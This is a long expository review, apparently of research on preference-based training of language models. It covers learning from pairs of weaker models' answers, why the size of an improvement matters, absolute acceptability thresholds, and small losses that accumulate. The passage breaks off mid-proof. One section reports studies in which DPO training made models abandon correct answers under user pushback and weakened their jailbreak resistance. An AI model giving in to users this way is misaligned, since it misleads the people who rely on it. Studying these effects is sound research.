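Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Preferring bullet points then gives the right label 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs does not weaken the pattern. On arithmetic problems, a simple classifier given only formatting ranked preferred answers above rejected ones 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Mixing answers from nine models raised the average for three of four students, though the average remained well below that from the judged data.

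Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judged data with a single pair on two students, so the two papers disagree. This may be because they used different students and mostly different teachers. Training length may also matter, since Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps, while the Olmo team found it important to stop early.

### Traits that come with the better answers

A student can also learn habits that no single pair displays. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, then counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer when a user objected. For the 7B Olmo 3 model designed for ordinary conversation, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

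In nearly half of the training pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

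Only 4% of the data contained more than one exchange with the user. Users corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. Imitating the preferred answers caused less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast better and worse answers caused at least as much as DPO. This is the dangerous case from the theorem, in which the better teacher has more of a fault that the student already has.

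Geng and colleagues saw something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. Qwen 3B resisted them less well than Qwen 1.5B, and training the student to prefer Qwen 3B's answers cut the student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The gap between the teachers can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resisted better than Llama 1B, yet training on their pairs also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0.

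### What a weaker human could contribute

Geng and colleagues' main experiment ranked the answers in each pair by which model was larger, so nobody had to judge them. The result does not show that people can reliably compare two outputs by a model more capable than they are. Other research does use weak judges. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a 2025 study by Tao and Li, who trained a weak model on labelled comparisons and had it label new pairs for a stronger one. The weak model's labels sometimes worked as well as human labels or better. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used 3B models to improve 7B and 8B models, and found that some rival methods made the stronger model worse.

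Delta learning suggests that people could instead make pairs in which they already know which answer is better. Geng and colleagues propose collecting light human edits of weak answers, or deliberately damaging existing ones. A doctor who could not improve the model's summary of the migraine trials could take a simpler summary, check it against the largest trial, and make a copy that misreports that trial's result. The doctor would know which version was better without finding an error in anything the model wrote. If the doctor instead polished the wording of a summary that already misreported the trial, both versions would contain the error and the model would learn nothing about it from the pair.

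No one knows whether pairs like these would improve a model beyond human ability. The students that improved by training on weaker models' answers had at most 8 billion parameters. The Tülu student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, so the pairs may have drawn out abilities it already had. The researchers also used benchmarks with known answers to choose their training settings. A supervisor without such benchmarks might not notice when training had gone too far, because the signs are not always as obvious as 81 headings.

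## When the size of an improvement matters

A pair of weak outputs can show a model which way to improve, but not how much that improvement is worth compared with others. This matters because improving on one prompt often makes a model worse on another, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of each change.

### Why improvements compete

The size of an improvement matters partly because a language model has limited capacity. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so changing the parameters to improve one answer changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, worth 2, 3 and 1 points. The model has a single parameter and initially gives each answer a third of the time. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the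 second less likely, so the model cannot make both more likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the parameter, because the first answer is better than the third. With β = 2 in the DPO formula, the best answer's share falls from 33% to 19% and the average value falls from 2 to 1.88. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Gopalan and colleagues note that training a reward model first and then using reinforcement learning cannot lower the average in this way, so the fall is due to DPO. But the example shows that when a model has limited capacity, its trade-offs can depend on which pairs the developer compared most often, regardless of the answers' values.

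Improvements also compete because developers usually penalise a model for departing from its starting behaviour. If the model could set every probability freely, the best policy under such a penalty would be

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/λ) / Z

where λ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the better of two answers half the time on each of two prompts, and λ = 1. If the better answer is worth 5 points more on the first prompt and 0.2 more on the second, the best policy gives it 99% of the time on the first and 55% on the second. A developer who knows only which answers are better has no reason to treat the two prompts differently.

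Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, looked for such trade-offs in a DPO training run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out examples. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples the loss ended higher than it started. Some of these increases may be due to poor generalisation rather than a trade-off.

### One large improvement against two small ones

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B leaves the error but polishes the writing on the other two prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. A method that counts wins selects Model B, which wins on two of the three prompts, even though A's improvement is worth 250 times as much as B's two combined.

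They prove that any algorithm that receives only ordinal data will make this kind of mistake for some set of available models and some consistent way of valuing them, failing to select the most preferred model in the set.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. A developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers model 1, while one who cares more about the second prefers model 2. Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they would produce identical data. An algorithm must therefore select the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

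Here, "only ordinal" means that each record contains only a prompt, two answers to it, and a yes-or-no label for whether the first answer is at least as good as the second. The data do not include how much better one answer is than the other, or how often the evaluator would make the same choice again. No label compares answers to different prompts.

The theorem therefore does not rule out other kinds of relative judgement. An evaluator who compared models A and B as wholes could settle the medical example with a single judgement that one is better. An evaluator could also compare the improvements themselves and judge which matters more. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking preferences by their strength is enough to recover the value of every option, up to the choice of unit and zero point. However, Whitfill and Slocum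 suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer overall.

### Choice frequencies as a measure of size

The Bradley–Terry model might solve this problem, since it infers the size of an improvement from how often evaluators choose one answer over the other. Developers usually have only one choice per pair, and even knowing the exact frequencies would not be enough if they reflected something other than importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare two corrections. One fixes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. Evaluators would prefer both corrected answers nearly every time. If each wins 99 comparisons in 100, Bradley–Terry gives both corrections the same size, 4.6 points.

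The formula could represent the difference in importance only with unrealistic choice frequencies. If the spelling correction is worth 4.6 points and the medical one is worth 500 times as much, the medical gap should be about 2,300 points, and an evaluator would choose the dangerous answer about once in 10^998 comparisons. Real evaluators misread an answer or click the wrong button far more often, so frequencies mainly show how easily and consistently people can tell two answers apart.

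A related assumption is that a given difference in value always has the same effect on choices. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods usually apply one fixed β to every training example, which treats preferences as equally decisive across prompts and annotators. If people choose more carefully on some prompts than on others, the fitted scores are not in the same units across prompts, as the trade-off requires them to be.

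### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy was to have annotators rank two answers and enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical. The researchers chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 need not mean five times the quality of a rating of 1.

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, on answers from Chatbot Arena and from an Anthropic dataset of conversations. They reported informally that each judgement took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation to put the amounts on a common scale. Some labels used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money.

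The labels are still relative, because a payment of $5 measures the difference between two answers, not how good either one is. A doctor might pay $5 to replace a migraine summary that invents a trial with one that only misreports the largest trial, but should not use either. We need to know how good the answers are to decide whether a model is good enough to use, but not to choose between models, because adding the same amount to the value of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the models' order.

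To check whether the amounts contained useful information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then compared both models' predictions with the amounts for held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had 55.92% lower squared error. Some advantage was to be expected, since DPO does not train a model to predict amounts. On a small separate set of pairs, agreement between annotators was about 67%.

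They also compared the distribution of amounts with the logistic curve and found it more sharply peaked, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weaker, because Bradley–Terry describes the errors in repeated choices between the same two answers and allows any distribution of true differences across the pairs a developer collects.

### What the payments improved

Whitfill and Slocum used the payment amounts in a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers' probabilities. The modified version trains the model to match that gap to the payment, so larger payments call for larger changes in behaviour, and very small ones call for hardly any.

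A small test offered a choice between two models that differed on three prompts. Annotators gave choices and payments for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The researchers piloted several versions of the test and expanded the one with promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

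A second experiment used a reward model in place of people. The modified method received the exact difference in reward for each pair and reached an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. This shows what knowing the size of each improvement could add if people reported it perfectly.

The third experiment trained a 7B model on the human payments. The Arena-Hard benchmark measures win rates against GPT-4, MMLU tests knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness.

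| Measure | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| MMLU | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.3% | 33.7% |

Training on payments got about as many pairs right as DPO, but more of the important ones and fewer of those that differed only in style. Whitfill and Slocum predicted this pattern, though the differences are modest. The results depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, training on payments favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while with a stronger one both did so only 34% of the time.

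### Simpler labels for strength

Annotators can indicate the size of an improvement without giving a number. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it hard to report exact values and that calling a preference "strong" or "weak" is often easier. Many datasets already contain such labels. Llama 2's developers experimented with using them by requiring a wider gap in scores when annotators called an answer "significantly better", and they set the widths by hand.

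Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn from the data how large a score gap separates one label from the next. On a benchmark for reward models, their method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average score gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry, though a penalty that keeps the learned gaps small may explain part of that drop. On new pairs with seven possible labels, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time.

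Kaufmann and colleagues found less benefit from stated strength. Labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and annotators' response times were not useful. But agreement has the same weakness as choice frequency, because all four annotators would agree on the spelling correction as readily as on the medical one. The strongest verbal label can also cover improvements of very different sizes. "Significantly better" might describe both replacing a vague answer with a complete one and replacing a lethal dose with a safe one.

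### When users value different things

The loss of size information can be worse when users differ, because a few of them may care a great deal about something that slightly annoys the rest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call the worst-case ratio between the average value of the best possible policy and that of the learned policy a method's distortion. Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, roughly β/2, where β is how sharply users' choices respond to differences in value. If values run from 0 to 1 and each user makes one comparison, the exact limit is

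(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

or about 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons hide the best answer. Let β be 5, and suppose one answer contains a warning worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0 to the users who need the warning and 0.1 to the rest. The users who need the warning choose the answer containing it 99% of the time, and the rest choose it 38% of the time, so it wins about 50% of its comparisons. The other answers also win half their comparisons with one another. The data look like coin flips whichever answer contains the warning, so with many answers no method can reliably find the best one. Yet the answer with the warning has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

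Information about the size of a preference gets lost because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second group's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50%. If each user made several comparisons, a method could in principle use the patterns in each person's choices to identify the warning, but standard methods don't do this.

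Standard reward-model training can cause exponential losses for a different reason. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang construct an example with three answers, in which almost all the comparisons involve one that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons closely, which makes it less accurate on the rare comparisons between the other two answers. But the penalty for moving away from the starting model forces the policy to choose between those two, where the scores are least reliable.

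*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, makes this result less alarming. It shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers that users compare and the answers that the starting model gives. With no mismatch, and with a limit on extreme rewards, standard training has the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss remains moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Collecting comparisons on the model's own outputs therefore helps here too, although the lower limit still applies.

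Giving different answers to different users can reduce the loss further. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that uses information about each user and meets the same limit for many overlapping groups at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the policy is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. The system could then give the warning to those who need it, if it can identify them. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both are much lower than the theory's worst cases.

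### When order is enough

Ranking the candidates is enough when one is best on every case, because it then has the highest total whatever each case is worth. Counting wins also tends to work when the improvements are of similar size, which may be why DPO favoured the preferred model in 83% of the three-prompt trials. The size of an improvement matters when different candidates win on different cases or for different people, or when outcomes depend on chance, as with the gamble that usually wins but loses on average.

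Even then, a rough idea of size may be enough. Model A is the better choice whether its medical correction is worth 100 or 1, because B's improvements total only 0.4. The evaluator only needs to judge that the correction matters more than B's two improvements combined, which is itself a comparison. Whitfill and Slocum used comparisons of this kind in the three-prompt test, where annotators' preferences between whole models determined which selection counted as correct.

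## Deciding whether the best candidate is good enough

An evaluator can correctly rank answers, and even judge the gaps between them, without knowing whether any of them is fit to use. Training a model to choose among answers doesn't require that knowledge, but it is needed to decide whether to give any answer at all or whether to release the model.

### Why the level cancels out

Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model looks for the policy π that maximises

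J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λD(π, π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. D measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π₀, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the first term to

Σ π(y)(r(y) + c) = Σ π(y) r(y) + c Σ π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) + c

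The last step holds because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. The penalty does not depend on the rewards, so J rises by c for every policy and the best policy stays the same.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves this result and allows the constant to differ from prompt to prompt. This kind of training therefore does not depend on the constant that Bradley–Terry comparisons leave undetermined.

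A reward model's raw score doesn't show whether an answer is good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the score's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A reward model could give 5 to a poor answer on one prompt and 1 to an excellent answer on another, and still correctly predict every comparison between answers to the same prompt.

### Two dangerous answers and a clear winner

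Suppose someone asks a medical assistant how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams, but answer A is 8 grams and answer B is 20. Doctors who have to pick one choose A 95% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 3 points. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and λ = 1, the best policy also gives A 95% of the time.

The evaluators correctly preferred A, which is less dangerous than B. But the data and the resulting change in the model would have been the same if they had preferred a correct answer to a correct but confusing one 95% of the time. The comparisons therefore don't show that the assistant should give neither A nor B.

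Deciding whether to release a model raises the same problem, because a new version can beat the old one in 95% of comparisons and still be too dangerous to use. Deciding when to stop training raises it too. Comparisons can show that new versions no longer beat old ones, but not whether training stalled before reaching the acceptability threshold or passed it long ago.

### Making refusal a candidate

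One remedy is to add a third answer, C, in which the assistant declines to name a dose and sends the person to a pharmacist. Suppose C is worth 0 points, A −3 and B −6. If the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the best policy with λ = 1 refuses 95% of the time. If it starts by refusing only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, the best policy refuses 28% of the time and recommends 8 grams (answer A) 69% of the time. When the starting model hardly ever refuses, making refusal the usual answer takes a weaker penalty or a different starting model.

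The evaluator also needs to know more to prefer C to A than to prefer A to B, which requires knowing only that a bigger overdose is worse. To prefer C, the evaluator must know that 8 grams is unsafe and that leaving the question unanswered would do less harm. An evaluator who believed that 8 grams was safe would prefer A, and the model would learn not to refuse.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) makes this requirement explicit. Its rule for comparing answers to a legal question depends on whether the retrieved text supplied with the question contains the answer. If it does, attempting an answer beats abstaining, and the rule ranks attempts by whether the text supports them, then by correctness and completeness. If it does not, abstaining beats any attempt, and two attempts tie. The developers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. This keeps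 the model from learning to prefer the better of two answers when it should have given neither. But whoever applies the rule must first know whether the text contains the answer.

### Letting the evaluator reject both

Evaluators can also reject every answer on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use such rejections to fix the zero point of a reward model. With two answers, the probability of choosing the first is

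P(choose answer 1) = e^(R₁) / (1 + e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting both, which has a fixed score of 0. A positive score means that evaluators are more likely to choose the answer than to reject everything. When the scores are −3 and −6, as for the two overdoses, evaluators reject both 95% of the time. When the scores are 6 and 3, they reject both only 0.2% of the time, although the gap between the scores is the same.

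Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model that wrote endings for film reviews. An ending counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive, and a program added random errors to the classifier's scores to imitate human choices. The researchers then had the model write several endings for each of 1,000 prompts and picked the ending for each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

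Generating more endings raised their average quality, but the reward model also accepted more unacceptable endings, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. On a hard prompt nearly every candidate is bad, and each extra one gives the reward model another chance to overrate a bad ending. Rho and Lee therefore raised the required score as the number of candidates grew, to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 endings, stopped if the best one met the requirement, and otherwise generated 16 more. Wrongly accepted endings fell to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated evaluator had a built-in threshold, so the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a threshold, but not that people can apply one reliably.

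Annotation guidelines determine what a rejection means. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) tells annotators to reject both responses only when the problems are egregious, so a response that is not rejected may still be mediocre. *Aya Model* (2024) offers "Both good" and "Both bad" as separate options, which a plain tie would not distinguish.

Developers must also keep the rejections in the training data. Rho and Lee report that rejections were removed from an earlier HelpSteer dataset before training. They also warn against rebalancing the data. By their formula, removing half of the rejections would raise every answer's score by about 0.7 and make some unacceptable answers look acceptable.

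### Reference items from exam boards

Exam boards in England face a similar problem every year. The questions change, but a given grade is supposed to represent the same standard. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient* describes how examiners can help maintain that standard by comparing pairs of scripts, one from the current exam and one from an earlier exam whose grade boundaries are known. The examiners have to allow for the two scripts answering different questions.

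A method called simplified pairs uses the marks both scripts have already received in ordinary marking. It estimates the difference in marks at which the two scripts are equally likely to win. Suppose last year's boundary for a grade was 60 marks, and this year's scripts win half of their comparisons when they have 5 fewer marks than last year's. Then this year's paper was about 5 marks harder, and the boundary should move to 55. The method does not need a separate quality score for each script. *Research Matters 33* (2022) reports that it can therefore include many more scripts and match or exceed the accuracy of the older approach with less of the judges' time.

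The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. In a mathematics study, *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement* found that the estimated difference in difficulty closely matched the estimate from standard statistical methods. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* reports that the exam board used comparisons to confirm that two sets of grade boundaries in English Language were set at similar standards. But *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods*, by staff at the exams regulator Ofqual, notes that little research had checked such results against robust statistical methods, even though the comparisons were highly reliable.

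The same idea works for AI outputs. A reference summary known to sit at the threshold of 70 would beat all three summaries with true scores of 62, 60 and 20, but lose to two of the three with scores of 92, 90 and 50. Comparisons within each set could not distinguish the two sets. A saved checkpoint of the model can also serve as a reference, but it marks an acceptable level only if someone has checked its quality.

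A reference answer sets the standard only for its own prompt. Extending that standard to other prompts requires comparing answers to different prompts, as exam judges do when they compare scripts from different years.

### Ranking attempts that all failed

When an automatic test can say whether an output passes, comparisons can rank outputs within each result. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, built such a method, called Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), for AI agents that fix bugs in software. An agent makes eight attempts at each task, and tests give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Standard training methods reward each attempt relative to the others, so if all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from them. BSR adds the following steps:

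1. A program condenses the record of each attempt, keeping the agent's actions and removing its private reasoning.
2. The model that is being trained compares pairs of attempts with the same test result. Its instructions include a correct fix, which the agent did not have. For two failures, it picks the one that made more useful progress and labels its preference slight, clear or strong.
3. A weighted Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. BSR ignores scores close to the average and converts the rest into small bonuses and penalties.
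4. Each bonus or penalty is added to the test reward. The limits on their size guarantee that every pass earns more than every failure.

In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues compared only failed attempts and limited the adjustment to 0.15 in either direction. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents solved in two sets of real software problems.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, BSR | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, BSR |
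|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small but appear in every row. Each figure averages three evaluations of the same trained model, so the table does not show how much results vary between training runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not help the 14B model, which solved 30.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks when trained with them. BSR added about 20% to the model's training time, but 270 steps with BSR still beat 400 steps without it. Access to the correct fix probably made the comparisons easier, and developers will not have a correct answer for many open-ended tasks.

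BSR preserves the difference between passing and failing, but when all eight attempts in a group fail, it still encourages the best one. That makes sense for bug fixing, because a near miss can lead towards a working fix and the tests can block a bad patch before anyone uses it. The same procedure would encourage the model to recommend 8 grams if it were applied to the two paracetamol answers.

### Prohibitions that apply before the comparison

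For open-ended work without tests, a developer can write down what no answer may do. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines such prohibitions with comparisons. Its judge is an ordinary language model that follows written principles. Before comparing two answers, the judge lists prohibitions for the question, covering safety, the user's instructions and facts that must be right. It then identifies up to five important differences between the answers, turns them into weighted criteria and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A separate program averages the scores.

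If only one answer crosses a red line, the judge must give the maximum score of 100 against it, which outweighs the other criteria. If both cross it, neither gets this penalty and the other criteria can still produce a winner. The 8-gram answer would beat the 20-gram answer here too.

The system also checks each answer on its own against requirements that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and raises or lowers its reward by a fixed amount for each one. These judgements are absolute, but their effect can disappear during training. If every answer in a group fails the same check, they all lose the same amount, and any method that subtracts the group's average reward removes the penalty. To enforce a prohibition, a developer would have to discard answers that break it before comparing the rest, and have the system refuse or call a person if none were left.

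Jia and colleagues report that, with a 235B model as judge, the system averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks of agreement with known preferences. The best conventional reward model averaged 84.3%, and a version of the system that scored answers separately averaged 86.1%. They then used the system to train a policy, which averaged 71.3 on five other benchmarks, compared with 68.4 when a conventional reward model supplied the rewards. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4.

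None of their ablations, which removed or replaced parts of the system, tested the red lines separately, so it is unclear how much these prohibitions contributed. A prohibition also works only if the judge notices violations. On a test of whether judges recognise answers that follow precise instructions, the 235B model scored 73.5%, but an 8B model scored 26.9%.

### Is a threshold cheaper than grading?

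All these methods need an absolute judgement from some source, so an evaluator who can set a threshold may never have been limited to comparisons. But the methods differ in how often they need such a judgement.

| Source of the level | Absolute judgement required |
|---|---|
| Refusal as a candidate | whether an answer is better than none, in each comparison with a refusal |
| Option to reject both | whether either answer is acceptable, for every pair |
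| Reference item | how good the reference is, once |
| Automatic tests | what counts as passing, once per task |
| Prohibitions | what to forbid, once, and whether each answer violates it |

The objection is strongest against the option to reject both, since an evaluator who can use that option reliably could also label each answer acceptable or unacceptable. It is much weaker against reference items. Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to check a summary of the migraine trials against the original papers, and 10 minutes to compare two summaries. Checking 200 summaries would take 4,000 hours, while checking one as the reference and comparing the other 199 with it would take about 53. If earlier comparisons had already ranked those 199, placing the reference among them would take 8 more comparisons, provided the judgements were reliable.

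The person who checks the reference doesn't have to be the evaluator. A specialist could verify one summary, and less expert evaluators could compare others with it. The reference might also help them notice errors, because a summary that misreported the largest trial would contradict one known to be right.

A single reference has limits. Evaluators would need to compare a summary with the reference many times to tell which was better if the two were close in quality, and evaluators who favour long answers would also favour a long summary over the reference. A summary could also beat the reference overall by being clearer and more complete, yet recommend an unsafe dose, such as 8 grams of paracetamol. Preventing this would require a separate rule against unsafe doses and an evaluator who knows the safe dose.

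## Losses too small to notice at each step

An evaluator may not notice that a new version of a model is slightly worse than the last one. One such mistake hardly matters, but over many training steps, small losses can add up to a large one even though every comparison looks fine. How large the total gets depends on which versions the developer compares.

### Coffee cups and semiorders

The discrimination threshold, written δ, is the smallest difference in quality that an evaluator can reliably detect. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce modelled preferences with such a threshold in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). Earlier theories of preference generally assumed that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C.

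Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's counterexample. A drinker prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Of 401 cups, the first contains one cube and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the first and last cups would be equally good to the drinker, but the drinker prefers the first.

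Luce called this pattern of preferences a semiorder. For a finite set of options, it comes down to one rule:

the evaluator prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

where u(x) is the quality of x. Suppose δ corresponds to half a cube of sugar. Cups with 1 and 1.4 cubes then taste the same, and so do cups with 1.4 and 1.8, but the drinker can tell 1 from 1.8.

Preference, unlike indifference, is transitive. If the evaluator prefers x to y and y to z, then x is better than z by more than 2δ, so the evaluator also prefers x to z. These preferences can't form a cycle, and a developer who replaced a model only when the evaluator noticed an improvement would never make it worse. The model can get worse when the developer also accepts versions that seem equally good, or when something else breaks the tie.

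### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, first published by the philosopher Warren Quinn in 1990, describes someone wearing a device that passes an electric current through their body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week the wearer can stay at the current setting or move up by one and receive $10,000, but can never move down. Adjacent settings feel the same, so the money seems to make each step worthwhile. Yet the highest settings are so painful that the wearer would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

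The wearer knows this from the start. In Quinn's example, the wearer can try any settings each week and compare them before the dial goes back to its previous position. These trials show that 1,000 is far worse than 0, but they don't seem to give the wearer a reason to stop at any particular step.

Some philosophers reply that at least one step must be a mistake. If the gains and harms can be measured on a single scale and added up, a series that ends badly must contain a step that did more harm than good. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, describes Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's version of this reply. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels. Some adjacent settings must then differ in how often they get each description. One might be called "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the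 next 96% of the time, which is evidence that the second hurts more. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 33,000 descriptions of each setting.

Luke Elson defends a similar view in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. In the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains must. Likewise, some step must be the first that isn't worth taking, although it is vague which one. Elson also gives a precise version, in which setting k brings a monetary benefit of 5k and harm from pain of about 1.333^k. Each step therefore adds 5 units of benefit, which outweighs the added harm through the tenth step (about 4.4 units) but not at the eleventh (5.9). On this view, a rule of accepting every apparent improvement fails because some of the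 improvements aren't real, and more sensitive measurements could reveal which ones.

Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree, because each step seems reasonable when someone faces it alone. They imagine a man with chronic back pain who is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He has good reason to accept, even if his pain already matches a setting at which the self-torturer should have stopped. They conclude that the whole series can be irrational without any single step being irrational. They call avoiding a life of pain a vague project, like writing a book. No particular minute of writing is necessary to finish a book, but someone who always reads one more newspaper article first will never finish it. Someone with such a project must reach an acceptable result overall, so they are allowed to refuse some steps that look worthwhile on their own.

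Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the self-torturer with an amnesiac, who at each step has forgotten the earlier ones and expects no further ones. The amnesiac ends up in the same agony but seems to have chosen reasonably every time. A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the current one is in a similar position. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, judging each step more accurately would not be enough, and the developer would also have to judge the series as a whole.

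Quinn's answer was to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. In training, that could mean limiting the number of updates or the total change from the starting model. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain, has done nothing irrational. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects instead that the answer doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000. White proposes judging each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the person adopted one. A developer who forgot to set a limit would then still have a reason to stop where a sensible limit would have been.

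### How errors add up in a ranking

In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2018) worked out how much an evaluator's threshold can distort a ranking. In their model, the evaluator is always right when two items differ by more than δ. When they differ by δ or less, it may give either answer, and repeating the comparison may not help. This is a harsher assumption than random noise, which averages out.

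Comparing only neighbours can produce a large error. Suppose a developer lists n versions of a model from worst to best, each exactly δ better than the one before, and wants to reverse the order. Bubble sort, a simple sorting method, compares neighbours and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Every difference between neighbours is within the threshold, so the evaluator may approve the existing order every time. The worst version then stays first, even though it is (n − 1)δ worse than the best.

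In a round robin, the evaluator compares every pair, and the developer ranks the items by their number of wins. However many items there are, this method never ranks an item above one that is more than 2δ better. The proof is short:

1. Suppose x is better than y by more than 2δ.
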